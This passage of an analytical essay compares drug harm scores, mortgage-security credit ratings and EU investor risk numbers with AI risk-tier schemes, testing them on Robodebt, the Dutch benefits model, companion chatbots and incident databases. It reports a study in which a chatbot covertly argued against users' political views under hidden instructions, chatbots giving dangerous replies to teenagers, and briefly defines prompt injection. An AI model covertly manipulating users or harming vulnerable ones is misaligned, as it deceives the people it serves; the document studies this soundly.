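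Oxycodone's British harm score, for example, would have seriously misled a US regulator. For *Ranking the harm of non-medically used prescription opioids in the UK*, van Amsterdam, Phillips and colleagues (2015) had nine experts score 13 opioids. Dubljević (2018), in *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies*, reports that oxycodone scored only 22, less than methadone's 30, although it had contributed to an epidemic in the US. The panel said that its scores depended on how widely people used each drug, and recognised that aggressive marketing could make oxycodone much more dangerous elsewhere.

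Nutt replied that his 2007 ranking, which averaged ratings from 0 to 3 on nine criteria, was imperfect but "good enough to be useful". The 2010 study had already improved on it by adding weights and a finer scale. Nutt also pointed out that every decision about a drug's class already reduces its harms to one point on a scale. Caulkins and colleagues answered that if the public finds several dimensions hard to understand, experts should explain them better instead of hiding them in one number.

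Caulkins and colleagues show that a drug's total harm score should not determine the law. A government cannot tell from alcohol's score of 72 and heroin's 55 whether the illness prevented by banning alcohol would outweigh the crime the ban created. But their argument does not justify the existing classes, which also put each drug on a single scale and don't disclose the weights. Nutt's reply shows that an explicit score is easier to examine and criticise than an unexplained class, but not that the score is accurate enough to replace the class.

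The scores are most useful when changing the weights barely affects the results. In the UK, LSD scored 7 overall and magic mushrooms scored 6. Neither comes close to heroin, however the weight is divided between harm to users and harm to others, yet all three are in Class A. Low use cannot explain the whole difference, because harm to users was scored per user.

A low score can also reflect the experts' lack of knowledge. Dubljević describes criticism of the low ranking of khat, a stimulant plant chewed mainly in East Africa and Yemen. Users there suffer harms that European experts may rarely see. A panel assessing an AI use could make the same mistake if none of its members knew the people affected.

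### Why is a wrong class so hard to correct?

Broman found a correlation of −0.26 between US schedules and the experts' scores, so drugs in stricter schedules tended to score slightly lower for harm. This figure counts alcohol, tobacco and e-cigarettes, which have no schedule, as zero. Without them, the correlation is about −0.28. Part of the mismatch is intentional, because medical use also affects a drug's schedule. But that cannot explain why heroin, which scored 82, is in Schedule I along with mushrooms, which scored 3.

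Cannabis scored 32 and has been in Schedule I since 1970. Campaigners first petitioned to move it in 1972. In 1988, a DEA administrative judge recommended a less strict schedule, but the agency refused. The US health department recommended Schedule III in 2023.

In April 2026, the Justice Department (2026) moved cannabis products to Schedule III if the FDA had approved them or a state medical licence covered them. Other cannabis stayed in Schedule I while the DEA held a hearing on moving it too. The hearing began in June, and DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* links to transcripts for 11 days. In October, the judge refused to hear more testimony but allowed new briefs about a federal watchdog's report, which had found "gaps" in how the government evaluates controlled substances (Angell, 2026, *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*). By 6 November,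 both sides had filed their final briefs and were waiting for the judge's decision (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*), 54 years after the first petition to reschedule cannabis.

The acting attorney general made the partial move outside the usual route, relying on his power to carry out an international drug treaty. He said the change would allow research into the drug's safety and effectiveness, so the lower schedule came before some of the evidence that might justify it. Under the order, the same plant can be in Schedule I or Schedule III depending on who sells it and for what purpose, which is closer to how AI schemes classify uses.

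Critics of the wider move to reschedule marijuana objected to a new standard that health regulators had used to judge its medical use. A DEA lawyer argued that they could not challenge the standard at the hearing, according to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*. As with the US inventories of AI uses, a new definition can change how something is classified even when the thing itself has not changed. Still, Broman's results suggest that Schedule I was a poor match for the harm cannabis does.

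Moving a drug into a stricter class is often easier than moving it into a more lenient one. Stevens and Measham describe UK drug policy as a ratchet, in which research can lead to tougher laws but rarely to more lenient ones. They add that once the government has banned a drug temporarily, it is politically difficult not to ban it permanently. Cannabis was a brief exception. The UK moved it from Class B to the more lenient Class C in 2004 but returned it to Class B in 2009, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Rankings by Harm* (2011).

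Drug classifications tend to get stricter rather than looser for political reasons. A minister who relaxes the rules on a drug may be blamed for the next death, while people who go to prison or miss out on a treatment because the rules are too strict attract less attention. AI regulators face similar incentives. One remedy would be to give each classification an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify keeping it, but an understaffed office could then let a harmful use leave the top tier by missing the deadline.

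## Why did risk ratings of financial products fail?

A credit rating is easier to check than a drug's harm score, because borrowers eventually either repay or fail to. Agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch have graded company bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, for about a century. The top grade is AAA, and anything below the BBB grades is called "junk". *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces Fitch's estimates, based on past defaults, of how often company bonds fail.

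| Grade when issued | Default within ten years |
|---|---|
| AAA | 0.19% |
| A | 1.85% |
| BBB | 3.74% |
| BB | 13.53% |
| B | 27.67% |
| CCC | 48.52% |

Fitch's 20 grades ranked companies well, since the default rate rises with each step down the scale. But the rating agencies then gave the same letter grades to mortgage securities, and many of those with top grades collapsed within a few years.

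### Cutting a pool of mortgages into layers

A bank that wanted to sell mortgages to investors first pooled several thousand of them in a separate legal entity. The bank then sold securities that paid investors from the homeowners' monthly payments. It divided the pool into layers, called tranches, so that investors took on different levels of risk instead of all carrying the pool's average risk. The bottom layer took the first losses and paid the most interest, and the top layer lost money only after the layers below it had become worthless.

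Coval and colleagues explain the effect with two bonds, each of which pays $1 or, with a probability of 10%, nothing. The safer layer fails only if both bonds do. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the bonds always default together, it is 10%, and the layer is no safer than either bond. For anything in between, the chance depends on the default correlation ρ, which runs from 0 to 1:

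chance that the safer layer fails = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

A correlation of 0.2 makes it 2.8%, and 0.5 makes it 5.5%.

The riskier layer fails if either bond defaults, which has a probability of 19% when defaults are independent and 10% when they always coincide. The two layers' chances of failing add up to 20% in every case, because layering redistributes risk without removing any. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence therefore gets the total right but underestimates the risk of the layer that is supposed to be safe.

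Analysts of company bonds had never needed to estimate ρ, the correlation between defaults, because they graded each company separately. Schemes for rating AI risk also judge each use separately. If 200 agencies build tools on the same language model, one fault could affect all the tools in the same week, and no single agency's file would show that shared risk.

### Layers made from other layers

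The lower layers were hard to sell, so banks pooled those from many deals and cut the pool into new layers, creating a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. About 80% of the new layers got a triple-A grade, although the pool consisted mostly of lower-rated pieces, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash. In the two-bond example, combining two of the riskier layers from separate pairs gives a new top layer with a 3.6% chance of failing. That is safer than the original bonds, but this figure holds only if the four bonds default independently. If all four always defaulted together, the chance would be 10%, the same as for a single bond.

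Coval and colleagues tested how much such grades depend on the assumptions behind them. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. In every pool, the bottom layer absorbed losses of up to 6% of the pool, the middle layer absorbed losses from 6% to 12%, and the top layer absorbed the rest. They then combined the 40 middle layers into a new pool and divided that pool into layers at the same points. The table omits the plus and minus signs from the grades.

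| Assumption about the bonds | Top layer of an original pool | Middle layer of the repackaged pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5% default, correlation 0.2 | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% default, correlation 0.2 | AAA | BBB |
| 10% default, correlation 0.2 | A | Below the scale |
| 5% default, correlation 0.4 | A | B |

An error of 2.5 percentage points would barely change the grade of the bonds, which would stay in the BB band, but it would drop the repackaged layer from the top grade to the edge of junk. Yet both layers start with the same top grade, so an investor could not tell which was more fragile.

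### How the triple-A securities turned out

Moody's gave triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 it awarded about 30 every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of that year's triple-A mortgage securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which repackaged layers of other securities, did especially badly. Of 30 triple-A CDO layers that Merrill Lynch sold in 2007, 27 were downgraded to junk. S&P had estimated a 0.12% chance that a triple-A CDO layer would default within five years, but about 28% of them did, according to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012).

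A downgrade is a change of opinion, though, and does not mean that anyone missed a payment. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018) tracked payments on securities made directly from mortgages rather than from other securities. By the end of 2013, those rated triple-A had lost an average of 2.3%, and Ospina and Uhlig judged that the agencies had overrated them only modestly.

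This fits the simulation, in which the top layer of an original pool survives large errors and the repackaged layer does not. It also makes the 83% figure a poor measure of how much investors lost on triple-A mortgage securities. But an average loss of 2.3% is still high for a grade that implies almost none, and the losses would probably have been larger if the government had not rescued the banks and the housing market. Many investors were also hurt before any payment was missed, because they had borrowed to buy the securities and market prices collapsed.

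The grades were also in the right order within each deal, since a lower layer always loses money before a higher one, but the agencies misjudged the level of risk. A scheme for AI uses could fail similarly if it ranked uses correctly but set the threshold for scrutiny far too high.

### Correlation and benign data

All three agencies used models that included correlation between defaults, but their estimates of it were too low. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's had too few actual defaults to measure how mortgage securities fail together, so it relied on past changes in ratings and on its analysts' judgement. Moody's based each security's chance of default on the grade its own staff had already given, so any mistake in that grade carried over into the ratings of products built from those securities.

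The pools were also much less varied than they looked. About three quarters of the CDOs built on such securities consisted of mortgages from 2005 and 2006, when house prices were near their peak. A national fall in prices would hit all of those borrowers at once.

The agencies had little experience of such a fall. Subprime mortgages, which go to people with weak credit records, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, mostly during a housing boom. Lenders also lowered their standards, so even recent loans were a poor guide to how new ones would perform. Moody's had no model designed for subprime loans until late 2006, after it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

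Coval and colleagues recount a conference call in March 2007 in which an investment firm asked Fitch what its model depended on. Fitch's staff named borrowers' credit scores and steadily rising house prices. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year. Fitch therefore knew that its grades depended on rising house prices, but investors could not learn this from an AAA rating alone.

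Falling house prices made defaults both more common and more likely to coincide, so it is hard to say whether overlooking the correlation between defaults or relying on benign data did more damage. In the simulation, either error alone is enough to ruin the repackaged layer.

### Sellers who paid for their own grades

The bank selling a security paid the agency that graded it, and could hire another if the grade was lower than it wanted. Providers that classify their own AI systems have a similar conflict of interest. In 2010, a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee inquiry reported that the three agencies' combined annual revenue had risen from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products. By 2006, these products brought Moody's 44% of its revenue, compared with 32% for company bonds. Senator Carl Levin, who led the inquiry,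 concluded that the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis "for the money".

Weill (2010), in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, told the crisis commission that in early 2007 Moody's had believed the mortgage securities it rated had enough protection against losses. He was defending his employer, but the belief could have been sincere and still influenced by the fees. An analyst without good data on correlation has to choose a number, and it is uncomfortable to choose one that would lose the client.

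There is some evidence that banks shopped for ratings. The agencies later downgraded layers with one rating more often than layers with several, as we would expect if banks had shown a deal to several agencies and kept only the best rating. But many banks paid all three agencies to make a deal look very safe, and the type of mortgages in a CDO and the year they were made explained its performance better than which agencies had rated it.

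Companies also pay for the ratings of their own bonds, and those ratings did not collapse. Most companies sell bonds only occasionally, so losing one as a client does an agency little harm, whereas a handful of banks regularly brought the agencies mortgage deals. Analysts also have decades of company defaults to compare company bonds with, which makes it harder to rate them too generously. The payment system probably made the errors in mortgage ratings larger and slower to correct, but it explains them only in combination with the weak data.

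### Building a product to fit its grade

About 60% of structured products were rated triple-A, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate bond issues. A carmaker cannot easily turn itself into a triple-A company, but a bank could adjust the size of each layer of a CDO until the top one just qualified for that rating, because the agencies published the software they used to rate CDOs. Foreign investors wanted very safe assets that paid slightly more than government debt, which made it profitable "to engineer 'quasi' safe debt instruments", as the economist Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

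When banks design securities to meet a rating threshold, harmless errors in the rating model can become harmful. Suppose an agency's model is right on average, but makes half of all pools look half as risky as they are and the other half look 50% riskier. These errors would cancel out if banks picked pools at random. But a bank that can run the model itself will choose only the pools that look safe, so every security it sells will be twice as risky as its grade implies, even if no one lies.

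This could explain part of the gap between company bonds and CDOs even if the agencies had been equally careful with both, although nobody can measure exactly how much. Any published cutoff creates a similar opportunity. Canadian departments, for example, know that their AI system's score drops by 15% once they earn 80% of the mitigation points.

### Capital rules that rewarded the wrong grade

Regulators require banks to fund part of their assets with their owners' money, known as capital, so that owners bear losses before depositors do. From 2001, US rules based the capital required for a mortgage security on its credit rating.

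| What the bank holds | Capital required per $100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary home mortgages | $4.00 |
| Mortgage securities rated AAA or AA | $1.60 |
| Mortgage securities rated BB | $16.00 |

With $8 million in capital, a bank could hold $200 million of mortgages or $500 million of triple-A securities made from similar mortgages. A 2% loss on the mortgages would cost it $4 million, half its capital, while the same percentage loss on the securities would cost it $10 million and make it insolvent. If the rating was too high, the rule therefore encouraged banks to buy more of the overrated asset and hold less capital against each dollar of it.

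Coval and colleagues note that the rating agencies stressed that their grades only ranked securities by risk. But the capital rules treated each grade of mortgage security as a fixed amount of risk, so a bank needed no more capital for a fragile triple-A security than for a sturdy one.

The grades also did not reflect the economic conditions in which a security was likely to fail. A bond that pays unless a hurricane strikes and a top CDO layer that pays unless the whole economy slumps could have the same chance of default, and so the same grade. But the CDO layer fails when a bank that holds it is also losing money on its other loans. Coval and colleagues argue that investors should have demanded much higher interest on CDO layers for this reason, but mostly did not because they compared securities by grade.

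High ratings also reduced scrutiny inside the banks. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that $40 billion in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". In 2010, Congress ordered US regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules.

### The EU's risk number for small investors

Since 2018, companies that sell packaged investments to ordinary people in the EU have had to print a risk number from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest) on a short information sheet. The company calculates the number itself. It uses past prices to estimate how much an investor would lose in the worst 2.5% of outcomes over the recommended holding period, then converts that loss into annual volatility, a measure of how widely returns swing. *Methodology for the Presentation of Risk*, an annex to the EU rules, sets the range of volatility for each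 risk number.

| Market risk class | Annual volatility |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.5–5% |
| 3 | 5–12% |
| 4 | 12–20% |
| 5 | 20–30% |
| 6 | 30–80% |
| 7 | Over 80% |

A separate rating for credit risk, the risk that whoever owes the money cannot pay, can raise the final number but not lower it. An override rule also puts any product priced less than once a month in class 6, unless a suitable benchmark is available.

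A dispute over a German property fund shows how the formula can go wrong. In December 2023, the manager of UniImmo: Wohnen ZBI, which owns 765 mostly residential properties, gave the fund a risk number of 2 and described the risk of losses as low. In June 2024, after a special revaluation, the manager cut the price of a share from €50.74 to €42.26, a drop of 16.7%. A few days later, it raised the risk number to 3.

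According to OLG Nürnberg's *Aussetzungs- und Vorlagebeschluss* (2025), a ruling by the appeal court in the case, the manager published a new price every trading day but had each building valued only once every three months. The daily price therefore moved very little, whatever was happening to the property market, and the formula treated this as low risk. The formula also requires only two to five years of price history, which can easily miss a downturn, as the agencies' mortgage data did.

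A consumer association sued, arguing that a price based on quarterly valuations is not really a monthly price and that the fund belonged in class 6. LG Nürnberg-Fürth's *Endurteil* (2025), the first judgment in the case, barred the manager from showing a 2 or a 3. The appeal court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what "prices" means in the rule. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, knew about the fund's low number and had not objected. EIOPA, an EU financial supervisor, declined to say whether such funds belong in class 2 or 3 or in class 6 while the case was pending. German funds of this type hold well over €120 billion and usually show a number between 1 and 3, so the interpretation of "prices" could raise their ratings by three classes or more.

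Class 6 may be wrong too. The law firm Heuking objected, in *Discussions about the right risk indicator for open-ended real estate funds* (2025), that this class implies volatility of 30–80%, while property mostly shows 5–15%. On those figures, class 3 or 4 would be about right. The manager could also avoid class 6 by paying for monthly valuations, which would change the fund's rating even though it held the same buildings.

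The price drop alone also doesn't prove that a rating of 2 was too low. If returns follow a bell curve with no average growth, a product at the top of class 2 has a 2.5% chance of losing more than about 9% over one year, or more than about 20% over five. A loss of 16.7% is therefore possible in class 2. How the manager arrived at the rating is better evidence against it.

The number also leaves out the risk that investors cannot get their money back when they want it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/653* (2017) names this liquidity risk as one of the three most important, but the calculation combines only the other two. In the first quarter of 2026, three German property funds stopped buying back shares, according to the rating agency Scope (2026). *Bafin zu Schutzinstrumenten bei offenen Immobilienfonds* (2026) reported that BaFin maintained such suspensions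 are a protective tool, not a failure of the system. That may be right, but an investor who needed the money in March would not have learned of this risk from a rating of 2 or 3.

The UK kept the same indicator when it left the EU. Its Financial Conduct Authority found that the formula could give some risky products too low a score, and in 2022 it ordered venture capital trusts, which invest in small young companies, to show a score of at least 6 regardless of their price history.

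## Would the criteria have flagged AI uses that later caused harm?

Chemicals, drugs and mortgage securities had been in use for years before anyone could judge their ratings properly. AI has a shorter history, but courts and official inquiries have already examined serious harm from several uses. The table assesses three of these uses on the five criteria, based only on what an assessor could have known when each began.

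| Criterion | Dutch benefits model, 2013 | Robodebt in Australia, 2015 | Companion chatbot open to 13-year-olds, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Families could owe tens of thousands of euros | People could owe money for benefits they were entitled to | Usually minor, but a child in crisis could get dangerous replies |
| Scale | Every family that claimed the benefit | Everyone whose tax and benefit records disagreed | Unknown, possibly millions |
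| Reversibility | Poor for a family that had lost its home | Poor for people who had borrowed to pay | None for the worst harm |
| Vulnerability | High | High | High |
| Autonomy | Selection stopped payments before an official decided | Software raised debts automatically | Nobody checks a reply before the child reads it |

All three look worrying on most criteria, but that doesn't mean a scheme would have put them in a high tier. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, is a useful test because it predates ChatGPT.

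### The Dutch childcare benefits model

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities began using a model to pick out childcare benefit applications that might be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. Developers built the model by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. It scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The highest-scoring applications went to an official, who could not see the reasons for the score. A family's payments stopped as soon as the model selected its application.

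A missing signature could then be enough for the authorities to reclaim everything the family had received. Poorer families often owed the most, because the benefit covered up to 96% of their childcare costs. Parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters automatically lost the right to repay in instalments if they owed more than €3,000. Some families lost their homes, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

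By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on putting things right, according to ministerial answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026)). The effort itself initially misclassified about a third of these victims. A quick first check turned away 14,805 parents who were recognised only after a fuller assessment.

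The 2021 proposal would have made the model high-risk, because its list included systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. This is weak evidence of foresight, since the cabinet had fallen three months before the proposal was published. But an assessor in 2013 could have reached the same conclusion from the repayment rules and the incomes of the people affected. Nobody applied the criteria, so they did not fail here. Amnesty International found that the tax authorities had not assessed the model's effect on human rights before using it.

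Scrutiny of the model would probably have caught the citizenship factor, but much of the harm might still have occurred. The repayment rules also ruined families that officials had selected in other ways. In one case, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Amnesty International does not attribute the whole scandal to the model. An assessor therefore has to examine both how the software selects people and what happens to them afterward.

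### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly figures for many of them. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the software divided the yearly income by 26 and raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had reported.

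Suppose a cleaner earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, went on benefits and correctly reported no income for the other half. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would apply that average to her 13 fortnights on benefits and calculate that she had failed to report A$13,000, although all her reports were true.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That averages roughly A$4,000 per person. Some people took out loans or emptied their pension savings to pay. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report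 of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Robodebt belonged in the top tier on the five criteria, and judging this didn't require hindsight. Anyone with the cleaner's payslips could have found the flaw, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method had no legal basis.

However, a scheme for AI might never have considered it, because the calculation is a single division. The AI Act as adopted covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The 2021 proposal had a broader definition that included "statistical approaches", so lawyers could have argued for or against coverage. Canada's questionnaire would apply but might not place it in a high tier, since Canada put its own model for recalculating unemployment benefits in the lowest one.

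The Royal Commission recommended a body to monitor automated decisions by government agencies, whether or not they use AI, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. This scope is better for benefits decisions than one limited to AI, because a false debt does the same harm when simple software produces it.

### Chatbots and teenagers

Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022 and accepted users from the age of 13. ChatGPT followed two months later. Under the 2021 proposal, the main duty for most such chatbots would have been to tell people they were talking to a machine. The proposal would also have banned systems that exploit children's vulnerability in order to distort their behaviour in harmful ways, but a company that only wanted to keep children chatting could have argued that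 the ban did not apply.

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI character. His mother sued Character.AI and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it along with several similar cases. The settlement does not resolve whether the chatbot caused his death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies that the chatbot caused his death.

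In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion services to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors to take breaks. New York's ban on certain features takes effect in 2027.

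An assessor in 2022 could have foreseen some of this. Character.AI's own age limit showed that children would use it, and adults had been forming attachments to Replika, an earlier companion chatbot, since 2017. The rating would have depended on whether the assessor considered a typical conversation or the worst plausible one. But the 2021 list mostly covered products and decisions about people, so the assessor would have had no opportunity to make that judgement.

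Other facts did not exist yet, such as how years of daily use would affect teenagers' friendships or mental health. The evidence on this is still poor. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 AI incidents involving minors, but some of these involved only a credible risk of harm. The collection also relies on reports of particular events. People may report a threatening reply, as they did when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in 2024, but they probably won't report a teenager's gradual withdrawal from friends.

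### Models without a purpose

The 2021 proposal classified systems by intended purpose, so it had no category for general-purpose models, which can write poems, screen job applicants and draft phishing emails. The drafters could have known about this problem, because OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, since 2020, and other companies were already building products on it.

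EU governments began discussing general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared, but the chapter on general-purpose models came afterwards. The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of these models to document them and share information with companies that build on them. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation if their capabilities are similar.

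Unlike severity or vulnerability, computing power doesn't measure harm, but developers know the figure before anyone has used the model. They keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models unless someone lowers it.

### How many incidents fall outside the high tiers?

Four well-known cases cannot show how often a scheme misses harmful uses. *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* criticises the AI Act for relying too little on empirical evidence. Researchers could supply some by checking which tier each system in recorded incidents would have been in.

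MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* applies the Act's risk tiers to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. A language model assigned 5% of the incidents to the prohibited tier and 26% to the high-risk tier, leaving about 69% outside both. An earlier version of the project, *AI Incident Tracker*, put 3% in the prohibited tier and 35% in the high-risk tier, leaving 62% outside both. The change could reflect new incidents or changes in the classification tool.

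The 69% figure should not be read as the Act's miss rate. Around half of the reported incidents involve software that generates video, voices or images, and many are scams. A fraudster who clones a voice to steal money is already breaking the law and is unlikely to obey an extra rule on documentation. The Act also requires labels on deepfakes, so a system outside the top two tiers may still face some duties. Still, the high share shows that much of the reported harm comes from misuse of ordinary tools, which a scheme based on intended purpose is poorly suited to catch.

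appliedAI Institute for Europe classed almost three in ten of its 641 AI uses as high-risk. If those uses caused incidents at the same rate as all others, they would account for almost three in ten incidents. The two MIT figures, 26% and 35%, are close to that. Taken literally, they would mean that the high-risk tier has almost no predictive value.

But the two samples are too different to support that conclusion. appliedAI's list consists largely of business applications, while the incidents include many consumer products with millions of users. Each incident also counts once, however many people it harmed, so a single fake video can have the same weight as a scandal with more than 40,000 victims.

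The tier labels are uncertain too. In *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which covers a larger collection of news reports, pairs of experts labelled 2,285 incidents, including by EU tier. Their overall agreement (kappa) was 0.74, but they started from labels suggested by a language model, which may have raised it. The models tested against the experts' labels matched their tier only 50–54% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then used one of these models to label all 54,386 incidents, so tier shares from the full collection are not reliable.

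### What incident databases leave out

Incident databases mostly contain incidents that journalists have covered. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that the AI Incident Database depends almost entirely on English-language media, which favour surprising or controversial stories. In AIAAIC, another database, 46.9% of incidents were in the US and 5.9% in China, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

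The total also depends on how incidents are counted. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The databases define incidents slightly differently, and the OECD's sometimes includes broader stories as well as single events. According to the paper, such counts are still probably a minimum for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported.

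This bias probably makes the high-risk tier look less dangerous than it is. A fake video of a celebrity attracts reporters immediately, but job applicants who never learn that software ranked them can't report it, and the companies that could reveal such cases rarely do. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents it studied.

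Severity scores are another weak point. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool behind the MIT figures. Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity ratings might differ from a human reader's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

Human ratings are not a firm standard either. In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters for each harm. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood. Real incidents should be easier to score than these imagined harms because more facts are available, but a regulator that wanted to rank incidents by severity should still have several people score the same ones first.

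### Did earlier warnings match the incidents?

Two studies compared recorded incidents with risks that companies or experts had identified. Allmendinger and colleagues used the risk sections of US stock market filings. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news media or elections.

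Companies write these filings for investors, so they have little reason to mention harms that won't cost the company money. The people who write the filings may later classify the company's AI systems for a regulator. If they start from the company's existing list of risks, they will tend to miss harm to people outside the company.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared security experts' ranking of risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came 12th in the incident data. In this attack, someone slips instructions into the text a model reads. The experts ranked misinformation 13th, but it came second in the incident data. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement between the two rankings, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to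 chance.

The experts could still be right, because a company may never notice a successful prompt injection or may keep it secret, while anyone can see a chatbot's false statement. Incident data can show that a neglected risk is real, but a low count is poor evidence that a risk is small.

### A feared harm with a small measured effect

Schemes can also overrate a use. Political persuasion by chatbots looked serious because it could affect elections and reach millions of people without anyone reviewing the conversations. The AI Act lists systems intended to influence voting as high-risk. In experiments described in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News), supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost four points out of 100 towards Donald Trump after about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language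 Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) surveyed 19,145 people and found chatbots more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

People in such experiments have to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that requirement. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 registered US voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

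| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Change on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But this explains only part of the gap. Among people who did receive a covert argument, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is much less convincing than a sustained argument.

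Timing may also explain some of the difference. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last read an argument days or weeks earlier. The covert effect looked larger among people who had an opening in the previous 24 hours, but the researchers warn against treating that comparison as causal.

The study is good evidence that a simple hidden instruction, on one issue, has a small average effect over two months. The open conversation had a large effect on the same population, so the study does not show that chatbots are unpersuasive. A company could also push harder or train a model specifically to persuade, but it might lose customers, because participants noticed even this restrained version and were slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot. However, the researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be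 easy to change and paid people to use the chatbot, so the effect in ordinary use could be even smaller.

The small effect also doesn't prove that close scrutiny was a mistake. If all five million voters in an election used the chatbot, an effect of one percentage point would amount to 50,000 votes. Nobody would have known that the effect was small without a study like this. The result does justify a lower estimate of likelihood for this form of persuasion. The earlier experiments measured only the hazard of a persuasive conversation, and the risk also depends on how often such conversations happen.

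### Where the misses came from

The criteria's scope was the main problem in three of the four harmful cases. Robodebt was too simple to count as AI under many definitions, companion chatbots made no decisions about their users, and general-purpose models had no intended purpose to classify. The Dutch case clearly met the criteria for a high tier, but nobody had assessed it.

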